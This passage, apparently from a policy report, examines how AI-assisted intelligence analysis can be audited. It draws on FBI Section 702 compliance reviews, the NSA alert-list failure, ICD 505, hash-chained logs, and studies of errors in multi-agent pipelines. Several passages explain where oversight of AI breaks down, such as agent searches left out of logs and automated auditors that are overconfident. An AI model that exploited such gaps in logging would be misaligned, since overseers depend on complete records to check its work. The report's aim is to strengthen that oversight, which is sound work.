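The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to less than 1 percent in the year from April 2024. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thinks the written justifications probably helped, because they made people think about the standard before searching. But the FBI introduced other reforms around the same time, including a setting that left Section 702 data out of searches unless the user asked for it, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the justifications.

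The justifications also made the reviewers' work easier. Staff do not have to write them for searches about foreigners, and when reviewers ask about such a search weeks or months later, the person who ran it may not remember why. One field office has required justifications for every search since 2023, and its agents and analysts told investigators that they liked having a record made at the time of the search.

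Detailed logs let the reviewers separate serious violations from trivial ones. Between April 2024 and April 2025 they examined about 9,089 searches for Americans and found that 127 broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard: 37 because of typing errors, 13 because the user had left out an approved limit on the search, and 18 because the user had too few facts to justify the search. The other 59 broke procedural rules, mostly because the user lacked a lawyer's approval.

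Reviewers could check every logged search for an American partly because there were so few. Official estimates of these searches fell from almost 3 million in the year to November 2021 to 5,518 in the year to November 2024. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, gives a figure of 7,413 for 2025. It also reports that searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. That count can help overseers decide which searches to examine, though it doesn't explain the increase.

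Overseers know much less when they have no such logs. The FBI also carries out inquiries it calls "assessments", which are not intelligence assessments. It relies on staff to report their own violations of the rules for these inquiries. Congress's audit office, the GAO (2026), found that the FBI believed self-reporting probably undercounted violations, but that the FBI had not examined whether other tools could find more.

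### The searches that nobody logged

The FBI's compliance rates cover only what it counted as a search. In August 2024 the National Security Division learned of a tool called the "advanced filter function". According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, written by critics of the program, an FBI employee looking at a foreign target's communications could choose someone from a list of people in contact with the target and read what that person had written. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so it did not count these uses, and employees probably did not get approval or record their reasons.

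The FBI disabled the tool in early 2025. The Division told the court that it did not then have the historical data needed to determine whether past uses were proper. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the tool more favorably, as a menu that helped agents narrow their searches. If agents were only sorting communications they were already entitled to read, the harm to privacy may have been small. But without the data, nobody can test either account.

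The missing uses could substantially change the compliance rate. Suppose staff used the filter 1,000 times to look for Americans, and half of those uses were improper. Adding them to the 9,089 logged searches would lower the rate from 98.6 to 93.8 percent. The true numbers could be much higher or lower.

An AI system could easily create the same kind of gap. Suppose an analyst types one question, an agent turns it into 200 searches, and a ranking model discards most of the results. If the agency defines a search as only what the analyst typed, the log will look complete but omit the agent's 200 searches.

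### The NSA's alert list

In 2006 the surveillance court began to let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom and when, but not what they said. Analysts could search them only with a number that they had reasonable grounds to connect to a terrorist group. The NSA also automatically compared each day's new records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts. For more than two years, the NSA told the court in regular reports that the numbers on this list had met the same standard.

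Justice Department lawyers discovered in January 2009 that most of the numbers on the list had not met the standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in a declassified order of March 2, 2009, that 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers, or about 11 percent, had met it.

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the court in a declaration, which the government has also declassified, that the people who prepared and reviewed the reports had not shared an understanding of the terms in them. He also said that "no single person" had a complete technical understanding of the system. An agency has an interest in describing a violation as confusion. Walton did not accept the NSA's claim that it had thought the standard applied only to archived records. He wrote that the program's privacy safeguards had "never functioned effectively", and he required the NSA to seek the court's approval for individual searches.

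The program had court orders, written procedures and regular reports, but the reports described a system that did not exist. An auditor could have found the error without understanding the whole system, by comparing the alert list with the list of approved numbers. Auditors can check an AI system in a similar way. If the agency says the system never uses reports from a known fabricator, auditors can plant a harmless test report under the fabricator's identifier and see whether it reaches the model.

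### From legality to quality

The FBI's reviewers have a much easier job than an auditor of analysis would, because they apply a short legal standard to one search at a time. No comparable rule determines whether "evasively" was a fair description of the driving, and trained raters often disagree when they score finished reports. The legality of a search also doesn't show whether it turned up anything true or important.

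The methods of keeping and checking records carry over. Agencies can require users to record their reasons when they make a decision, have someone else read those reasons, and test whether the software does what its documentation says.

But counting bad searches can't reveal good searches that nobody ran. The FBI's searches for Americans fell by more than 90 percent in the year to November 2024. FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that staff were avoiding searches they should have run, because of the paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline. Nobody had analyzed the reasons for the decline. A compliance reviewer wouldn't count a missing search as a violation, but for an auditor of analysis it may be the most important failure in the assessment. An agency that adopted the FBI's method unchanged could end up rewarding analysts for searching less. It could reduce this risk by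 choosing some assessments at random and having a second analyst run the searches that a careful colleague would have tried.

The FBI also keeps poor records of refusals. The deputy director must approve the most sensitive searches, and Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, said he had turned down several. The FBI keeps the requests it approves but does not track those it refuses, so it could not give the DOJ Office of the Inspector General any examples. Without records of refusals, an auditor can't tell whether the approver was too strict. An auditor would have the same problem with a log that kept only the machine suggestions an analyst accepted.

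### What ICD 505 requires

American intelligence agencies have had a common rule on AI since January 17, 2025, when ODNI issued ICD 505. The amended version, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reflects President Trump's repeal of earlier orders on diversity and other subjects.

ICD 505 requires each agency's AI to be "auditable for performance and compliance with relevant guidance". The agency must audit its AI periodically, in a way that lets its own personnel review and verify the results, and must enter every model in a central registry. It must also keep an AI system's outputs traceable to the input data "to the maximum extent practicable". Where relevant, the design of an AI system must allow analysts to follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. People remain responsible for any analysis that uses AI. Agencies should tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they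 receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.

These rules leave most of the important decisions to the agencies. ICD 505 does not define "practicable" or specify what a run log must contain, how long to keep it, or how often to conduct audits. An agency could comply by testing a translation model once a year, without tracing how the model affected a particular assessment. Agencies can also waive the minimum risk practices if they report the waiver to ODNI's chief AI officer within three days. Most of the directive, including the audit and registry rules, does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as the public.

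ICD 505 may no longer apply in full. It relies on NSM-25, a Biden administration memorandum, for its impact assessments and minimum risk practices. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 5, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It did not name ICD 505, which also rests on statutes, and ODNI still listed the directive afterwards. The audit and registry rules therefore appear to remain in force, but the directive now refers to risk practices that no longer exist.

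The memorandum ordered officials to issue a replacement policy on AI governance within 90 days, after which agencies must update their own rules. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reports that ODNI had already been working on new standards to speed up adoption. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* objects that the June memorandum gives agencies little guidance on protecting people's rights, whereas the framework that accompanied NSM-25 set out concrete steps and banned some uses. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes NSM-25 as outdated and a burden on the use of AI.

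The statute that calls for policies on retiring old models, as reproduced on congress.wiki, also requires the director of national intelligence to set policies on how agencies should audit models, what documents auditors should receive, and what documentation outside suppliers must provide. These policies could call for complete run logs, but the statute doesn't require this.

### Getting access to the system

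Overseers often depend on the agency they review for evidence. The Justice Department's reviewers cannot access the FBI's search systems independently, so they work from logs that the FBI generates. Under Dutch law, by contrast, the CTIVD, the committee that reviews the Dutch intelligence services, can demand direct access to the data they process. A reviewer who could try out the FBI's system might have noticed the filter function, which was missing from the logs.

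Overseers outside the United States have found similar gaps in automated systems. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) examined how the border agency uses passenger data, partly through automated rules, to select air travelers for closer attention. It found that the agency did not document these selections well enough for anyone to verify that they were all lawful. In 2022 the CTIVD reported on commercial tools that search many open sources at once, including collections of leaked personal data, and found the legal safeguards inadequate. An auditor of a language model that helps write assessments would also face undocumented selection and data from a supplier, although neither review covered such a model.

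Suppliers can make access even harder. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, points out that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own. The June memorandum tells agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That should help prevent unannounced updates. But an auditor also needs a right to use the system, which the memorandum doesn't provide, though agencies could write it into their contracts. For source-removal tests, the auditor only needs permission to run the same version many times with different reports, not a copy of the model's files.

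Clearances are another obstacle. ICD 505 says that if an AI system could reveal the classified data it has handled, its output should normally carry the highest classification of any of that data. One highly restricted report among 40 could therefore prevent most auditors from seeing the system's output. Agency staff can apply a lower classification where their guidance allows it, and could also give the auditor a version of the log that replaces the restricted report with an identifier and short description.

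Even overseers with access need enough people and the authority to act. The FBI's internal audit office had three full-time employees and three contractors working on national security audits, and more than a dozen vacancies. The PCLOB published its 2026 report as a staff document because the board had too few members to vote on it.

The public learns much less, and later. In March 2026 the surveillance court renewed the Section 702 procedures but raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The government then missed a legal deadline to declassify the opinion, Baratta reported that September in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026). The privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion on November 24. By then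 the program's statutory authorization had lapsed, and EPIC described the court's order as the only legal document allowing the program to continue. Outside experts therefore can't yet compare these tools with the one the FBI turned off in 2025.

### Making changes to a log visible

An auditor who obtains a log still has to know that nobody has altered it. Software can make changes visible by giving each entry a fingerprint, or hash, which is a number computed from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint:

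fingerprint(n) = H(fingerprint(n − 1), entry(n))

A toy version of *H* starts at 0, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Somebody could later change the second entry so that the analyst appears to have opened seven reports instead of six.

| Log entry | Original fingerprint | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Search returned 40 reports | 40 | 40 |
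| Analyst opened 6 of them | 86 | 87 |
| Analyst dismissed 1 warning | 03 | 10 |

The change alters every later fingerprint, so an auditor who knows the last one should be 03 can tell something is wrong. The toy version has only 100 possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find another set of entries that ends in 03. A real function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

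But anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute all the later fingerprints. So the agency has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to somebody outside its control, such as an inspector general or a court. If it does this every hour, nobody can rewrite an entry more than an hour old without creating a mismatch. The recipient doesn't need to see any secrets, because the fingerprint doesn't reveal the entries. The software should add random data to each entry so that outsiders can't guess a short one and check their guess against the fingerprint.

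The same method works when an agency has to delete a document for legal reasons. If the log contains only the document's fingerprint, the agency can delete the text without breaking the chain. An auditor who later receives another copy can check whether it is the same document.

A chain of fingerprints protects entries only after the software has made them. It would not have revealed the FBI's filter function, because the FBI's system never logged searches made with it. It would also preserve a false entry. To find missing entries, an auditor needs a second record from a separate system. If the database sent 412 documents to an AI tool but the tool's log lists only 405, seven are missing. The agency should also keep the log on a server where neither the analyst nor the AI system can change or delete anything.

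### Theft and reprisals

A more complete record can do more harm if it is leaked or stolen. A finished assessment may cite six reports without naming anyone. Its run log might contain all 40 reports consulted, the analyst's doubts about each informant, and searches that reveal what the agency does not know. A foreign spy who stole a year of these logs would learn far more from them than from the assessments.

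Even official systems with strong legal protection are at risk. In August 2025 the federal courts acknowledged sophisticated attacks on their electronic filing system, and Politico reported that the breach might have exposed the identities of confidential informants.

Agencies can reduce this risk by keeping informants' identities in a separate database and using code numbers in the log. An auditor could still see that five reports came from informant 17, and remove all five in a source-removal test. The software can also record each time someone opens a log and require two people to approve large downloads. These measures slow some audits. For example, an auditor who suspects that two agencies are using the same informant under different numbers would need special permission to check.

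Analysts also have reason to worry about their own leaders. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that a campaign of firings and clearance revocations is teaching intelligence officers to keep quiet. In May 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which had written an assessment that contradicted the president's claims about Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. Leaders could have used a detailed log to identify which analysts drafted the unwelcome sentences. If the analysts had used an AI system, leaders could also have seen who rejected a more convenient wording it suggested.

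Records can also protect analysts. After that assessment, The New York Times reported on e-mails in which Gabbard's acting chief of staff asked for the analysis to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against her or the president. Without the e-mails, it would have been much harder to establish who requested the rewrite. At Central Command, investigators often could not find out who had changed a report, which left analysts and their managers under suspicion.

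The FBI's experience suggests that promising leniency will not entirely remove analysts' fears. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI reviewed more than 800 cases under its procedures for improper searches and found negligence in only six. Staff still talked about "FISA jail", and the PCLOB report lists fear of professional reprisals among the factors that may have reduced searching. This evidence is mostly secondhand. None of the employees who ran searches and spoke to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General said they were reluctant to search, but several had heard that others were.

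An agency could identify analysts in the log by code number and let an inspector general reveal a name only for a stated reason. It could also keep complete records of the machine's actions but much shorter records of people's actions, limited to key judgments and decisions to dismiss contrary evidence. These measures would protect candid discussion while preserving most of what an auditor needs for replays and source-removal tests. The auditor would have less evidence about why an analyst accepted a judgment and would have to ask the analyst more often.

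But the agency's leaders can change such rules, and a president can replace the people who enforce them. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A statute would be harder to change, but the missed deadline for the surveillance court's opinion shows that an administration might not obey it. The agency could therefore split the key to analysts' names with a body outside the executive branch, such as the surveillance court, so that neither could reveal a name alone.

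## Comparing three ways to build the analysis

Overseers can examine only the records an agency's way of working produces, so what they can check depends a good deal on choices the agency made before anyone asked for an audit. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a neighboring state is preparing to mobilize its army reserves within three months. It has 300 recent reports that might help, including satellite images of depots, rail timetables and an agent's account of a draft decree. In one report, an intercepted call, an officer says reservists are getting notices for an exercise that takes place every May.

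### One question, three designs

A human team could read what it has time for, argue about it, and write an assessment with the endnotes that ICD 206 requires. The analysts read the officer's call, decide he is repeating a cover story, and don't cite it.

A single AI agent could instead search, weigh the results and draft the assessment in one run, while the surrounding software saves a complete log. The log shows that the agent retrieved the call, but the draft doesn't mention it.

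In a staged pipeline, separate steps search for reports, accept or reject each one with a reason, and extract statements, linking each to its source passage. Analysts review the hypotheses, assumptions and contrary evidence, and record their own estimate before they see the model's. A model then writes the draft, a program checks it, and a named person approves it. The record shows that the screening step kept the officer's call and that an analyst dismissed it as a cover story at 3:10 p.m.

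Something similar already exists in medical research. *A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline for Auditable Rule Discovery* (2026) describes a system that looks for rules in 68 public collections of physiological data and records a decision at every step, up to a human curator's review. Its developers withhold the prompts, the rules and the decision logs, and give reviewers a redacted example. An intelligence agency would probably have to restrict most outsiders' access in the same way.

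| Audit question | Human team with endnotes | Single AI run | Staged pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does each statement rest on? | **Yes.** Endnotes lead to the reports behind each judgment. | **Partly.** The draft has citations, but some won't support their statements. | **Yes.** Each statement keeps a link to its passage, and a program checks the link. |
| What did the analysis search and leave out? | **No.** The endnotes list only the reports the team used. | **Partly.** The log lists every report retrieved, but not which ones the agent discounted. | **Yes.** The screening step records a decision on every report retrieved. |
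| Which assumptions link evidence to judgment? | **Partly.** The team states the assumptions it noticed. | **Partly.** The agent can list assumptions, but they may not be the ones it used. | **Partly.** Analysts accept or reject each listed assumption, but may miss others. |
| Why this conclusion and not another? | **Partly.** An auditor can question the analysts, whose accounts may be wrong. | **Partly.** Reruns show which reports mattered, but not what the model learned in training. | **Partly.** Reruns test the model's estimate, but not the analysts' reasons for accepting it. |
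| Who changed and approved the text? | **No.** The agency need not keep drafts, edits or the approver's name. | **Partly.** The log shows that a model wrote the text, but not whether anyone read it. | **Yes.** Every edit and approval has a name and a time. |

These scores assume that each design works as intended. The single run's score on the search would fall to "no" if the agency saved only the finished text. The pipeline's "yes" on sources holds only if people correct the faults that the checker finds, since the staged research systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied still produced many unsupported statements.

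The human team's two "no" scores are based on the records that the rules require agencies to keep, but people could record much more. Ordinary software could log the team's searches and save each edit with the editor's name, which would raise both scores without any AI. The pipeline's "yes" on edits and approvals also comes from recording what people did, which an agency could do for a single run too. The pipeline's stages help mainly to document the search, because the screening step has to record a decision about each report.

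### What stages expose and what they cost

Saving each stage's output lets an auditor see where an error began. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) had one model plan an answer to a multiple-choice question, a second solve it and a third criticize the solution. Barrak could tell whether a stage had corrected an earlier mistake or replaced a correct answer with a wrong one by comparing each stage's answer with the answer key. An intelligence auditor has no answer key, so they would have to compare each stage's output with its inputs, as Hirsch and colleagues did.

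When the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, filled all three roles, the pipeline was only zero to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than a single call to the same model on three sets of questions. Every stage in that pipeline had access to the original question, which matters a lot.

*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested pipelines in which each stage saw only the previous stage's output. On one set of math problems, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model solved 79.5 percent in a single call but only 15 percent in a four-stage pipeline. When every stage also saw the original problem, the pipeline solved 55.5 percent. Across the comparisons where a single call was clearly better, this change closed a median of 63 percent of the gap.

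Much of the loss came from a first stage that had to list the quantities in the problem. When the researchers told this stage, in a three-stage version, to also keep "every relationship stated between them", the loss from hiding the problem from later stages fell from 36.5 points to 7. The mobilization case could go wrong in the same way. An extraction step might write "reservists received notices on May 3" and drop "as they do every year". The statement would be accurate and its citation would pass a check, but a model that saw only the list would not see the innocent explanation.

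These were small models doing math, and stronger models may lose less. In coding tests, *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) found that pipelines were no more accurate on harder problems than one call to a strong model, although they cost about three times as much. When a cheap model did the planning and the final review, the pipeline's solve rate was 10.6 points lower than that of a pipeline using the same model throughout. The cheap reviewer could rewrite answers and may have spoiled good ones, but the experiment can't separate the effect of its review from that of the cheap plan. An agency that uses a cheap checker should let it flag statements but not change them.

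The extra machine time hardly matters for an intelligence assessment. In a test on product recommendations, *The Future is Agentic* (2025) measured about 14.5 seconds for a single call and 63 seconds for a debate between two agents. The debate cost four times as much for no meaningful gain. People cause far longer delays. According to a June 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate or for someone to validate the sources.

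Whether splitting the work helps depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations. Teams did up to 81 percent better on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and up to 70 percent worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. In *LUMEN* (2026), a system for reviewing medical studies, a single strong model was best at deciding which studies were relevant, but extracting data from them in three passes caught enough errors to justify 2.6 to 3.9 times the cost.

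Weighing the evidence may be the worst step to divide among agents. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same budget of reasoning tokens for questions that require combining several facts. The single agents did as well or better. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when one agent can't make good use of all the material it is given, which might happen with 300 long reports. For the mobilization question, this evidence favors dividing up the reading and extraction, then giving one model all the relevant passages, with their context, for the judgment. An auditor could still examine the results saved before and after the judgment.

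### How errors pass between stages

An early error becomes harder to recognize as later steps build on it. If an extraction step misreads 20 military trains as 200, the next step may calculate a tenfold increase over last year, and the draft may then describe "unprecedented rail movements" without including the false number.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured this effect by planting 346 false numbers in a four-stage pipeline that analyzed company finances. Without the source documents, GPT-4o spotted 72 percent of them right after the first stage and 51 percent in the final report.

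The researchers then compared automatic checks at different points. With no checks, 60.7 percent of the planted errors survived to the final report. A check at the end left 58.4 percent, and checks at every handoff left 16.2 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, because the end check could report errors but not correct them, and the checks had the right figures to compare against. Still, checking was most useful at the first handoff, where it caught 75.4 percent of the errors. All three handoff checks together caught only 76.9 percent. In the mobilization pipeline, the most thorough check should therefore compare the extracted statements with the source reports.

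Corrections can also leave gaps in the analysis. In about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the pipeline removed the false number but a later agent failed to use the right one. A reader might take such a gap to mean that no evidence existed, so the log should record what the check removed.

A reviewer also needs access to the sources. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026), Bu, Peng and colleagues planted an error in the first stage of a pipeline and added an inspector. With two of the four models they tested, an inspector that couldn't see the original problem changed no answers. Showing it the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 points, depending on the model. A senior official who reads only the finished draft is in much the same position as the inspector that couldn't see the problem, and might easily approve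 the sentence about unprecedented rail movements.

### Proposals to speed up the cycle

Many practitioners see handoffs mainly as a source of delay. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance* argues that the traditional sequence of tasking, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination makes less sense when data is abundant and policymakers decide from minute to minute, though it concedes that each handoff adds control as well as delay. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) proposes replacing the sequence with teams of people and AI systems that collect, analyze and disseminate at the same time. These teams could act within their mission without referring decisions to superiors. The article says little about what the teams should record, although an auditor would have fewer natural places to find a saved result or an approval.

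SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), written with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, urges managers to automate parts of the analytic workflow. It suggests that review, which has "a heavy amount of human redundancy", could become more efficient. Some of that redundancy is valuable, because a leaner process in 2002 might have left out the manager from another part of the CIA who argued against relying on Curveball.

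Other proposals would build the records into the tools. A May 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief proposes that the sourcing standards cover the data given to an AI system, the prompts, and the reasons for choosing a model, and that the software apply them. Schlickenmaier (2023), in *Agile Analysis*, proposes a seven-step process in which data engineers and software developers join analysts and collection experts on one team. That could help with auditing if the developers set up logging before the analysts start work. His 2026 article on "software-defined intelligence" extends the idea to investment and policy across the agencies.

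*After the Intelligence Cycle* was written by people with a professional or commercial interest in the changes it recommends, and many of the authors discussed here have a similar interest in their own proposals. Grunspan used to direct the CIA's digital futures office, and both of her co-authors work there. *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024) lists Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, first among SCSP's leadership. The authors' experience is useful, but none of these proposals includes a test of whether auditors could do their job better.

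An agency can work quickly and still keep good records. Software can save a copy at every step without making anyone wait, and the agency can require pauses only for key judgments and final approval.

### Which choices matter most

The table ranks eight design choices by how much an auditor would lose without them. A choice ranks higher if omitting it would weaken the answers to several audit questions, and if nobody could recover what was lost afterwards.

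| Rank | Design choice | What the auditor loses without it | When the agency must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save everything each step received and produced, including rejected reports | Most of the search, and the inputs for replays and source-removal tests | Before the first run |
| 2 | Record what people accepted, changed and approved, as they do it | The people's part in the judgment | Before the first run |
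| 3 | Give each informant a stable identifier | Whether several reports have one origin | When reports arrive, though later repair is sometimes possible |
| 4 | Keep the exact model available | Any test after the vendor retires the model | Before signing the contract |
| 5 | Send fingerprints of the log to an outside body | Proof that nobody altered the record | Before the first run |
| 6 | Split the work into saved steps | Recorded screening decisions, and easy tests of one step | Later, but only for new assessments |
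| 7 | Link each statement to a passage | A quick route to the evidence | Later, if the log exists |
| 8 | Run an automated citation checker | Reviewers' time | At any time |

The order is a judgment and would change depending on the kind of work. For example, if a model only translates documents, the record of what people did should come first.

Saving what each step received ranks first partly because errors are hard to trace from output alone. An auditor who sees only a step's output can't tell whether the step misread a report or never received it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) gave a model the logs of failed runs by teams of AI agents and asked it to find the step that caused each failure. The model succeeded in 28 percent of cases with the full logs and in 16 percent with only each step's output.

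Many companies already keep logs that lack the detail an audit would need. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested five models on simulated runs with hidden faults. Given logs in standard formats, which record things like the order of the steps and whether each one finished, the models recognized nearly every failed run but found the step where the fault began at most 0.5 percent of the time. With the full record, they found it in 34 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers removed only the content of each decision, the rate fell to zero. A large drop was inevitable because they had planted the faults in that content, but an agency that logs only "screening step completed" would have the same problem.

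Stages rank sixth because an agency can get some of their benefit later from a good log of a single run. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that turns the record of an AI agent's session into a map linking the agent's claims to the files, actions and checks behind them. The software copies the records exactly, but another AI agent draws the links, so an auditor should treat the links as an interpretation. The map also can't recover a reason for rejecting the officer's call that was not recorded at the time. A single run with a full log is therefore easier to audit than a ten-stage pipeline that keeps only its final text.

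One possible backup is to hide a signal in the text as the agents write it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes this so that an investigator without logs can still work out which agent wrote which part. The signal would not show what the agent had read. The record of people's decisions has no such backup, as the investigators at Central Command found. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping approvals and waivers in the same chronological record as the technical data, which would let an auditor see who knew about a failed check and released the assessment anyway.

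### The reviewers' load

Even if the records are perfect, somebody has to read them. An agency that publishes 1,000 assessments a month, with 30 statements in each, has 30,000 statements to check. At three minutes per statement, a full check takes 1,500 hours a month, or full-time work for about ten people.

The checker from the earlier example, which caught 90 percent of unsupported statements and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, would reduce this considerably. If a tenth of the statements are again unsupported:

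flagged = (0.9 × 3,000) + (0.05 × 27,000) = 4,050

The checker flags 13.5 percent of the statements, and reviewing those takes about 203 hours. But it misses a tenth of the 3,000 unsupported statements, so 300 get through every month. If these are spread randomly across the assessments, about 26 percent of the assessments contain at least one.

Reviewers could find all 300 only by reading the other 25,950 statements, which would take nearly 1,300 hours. They can reduce the danger more cheaply by adding only the key judgments and a random sample of the rest. With three key judgments in each assessment, the monthly work would be:

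| What people check | Statements | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the checker flagged | 4,050 | 203 |
| Key judgments it did not flag | 2,595 | 130 |
| A random sample of the other unflagged statements | 500 | 25 |
| Total | 7,145 | 357 |

The sample will catch very few faults, perhaps six a month, but its purpose is to reveal a change in the checker. If a new writing model made errors that the checker recognized only half the time, 1,500 faults would pass each month instead of 300. The number of flags would fall from 4,050 to 2,850, and managers might wrongly conclude that the assessments had improved. The sample, however, would contain about 28 faults instead of six, a difference far too large to put down to chance.

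Three minutes is enough to compare a statement with a passage, but not to investigate an informant or look for reports that the search missed. An agency would need to set aside separate time for those checks, probably for a few important assessments. The main constraint on source-removal tests is money rather than time. Testing a judgment that rests on 40 reports costs about $180, so testing one such judgment in every assessment would cost $180,000 a month.

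### When output outgrows the reviewers

AI makes assessments easy to produce, so their number may grow faster than any team of reviewers. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that auditing becomes the bottleneck once an AI agent can write a research report in minutes. They propose measuring the effort an audit takes, alongside how many claims have evidence, whether the evidence supports them, and whether the report discloses contradictions. In the example above, if output doubled every year, checking the flagged statements alone would take 1,620 hours a month after three years, which is more than it takes to check everything today.

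Tailored products would make the problem worse. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, the essay in The Cipher Brief, suggests using AI to express the same analysis differently for each customer. If 20 customers each received their own version of 1,000 assessments, reviewers would have 600,000 statements to check. But the essay's design keeps the shared analysis separate from each customer's circumstances, so reviewers could check the shared statements once and use software to look for tailored versions that depart from them.

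Machines can also do more of the auditing, and they are improving at it, though from a low starting point. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study of logs from 127 multi-agent AI systems, in which the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5 percent of the time and the decisive step only 14.2 percent of the time. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports finding the exact step in 55.2 percent of its cases, after reorganizing the log to show which steps influenced which. The second result probably reflects better models as well as a better method.

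Automated auditors can also be too confident. Zhu and Pu included logs that fitted two possible origins equally well, so the right answer was that nobody could tell. Even when told to answer only if the evidence pointed to one origin, two of the five models named a single origin every time. Rasheed and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer working from the same evidence as the writer tends to check whether the report is consistent with itself, and so misses errors made at earlier stages.

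Still, people can measure the checker's miss rate without reviewing more statements as output grows. A random sample of 500 statements estimates it about as precisely for 240,000 statements as for 30,000. But sampling can't remove the faults it doesn't find, so with eight times the output and the same checker, 2,400 faults would pass each month instead of 300.

The agency also decides how much to publish. Reviewing an average assessment under the plan above takes about 20 minutes, so a team with 400 hours a month could review roughly 1,130 assessments after setting aside time for the sample. The agency could release up to that number as finished intelligence, starting with those that matter most to decisions, and label anything else a machine draft that no person has checked. Some decision-makers would use the drafts anyway, so the log should record who opened them.
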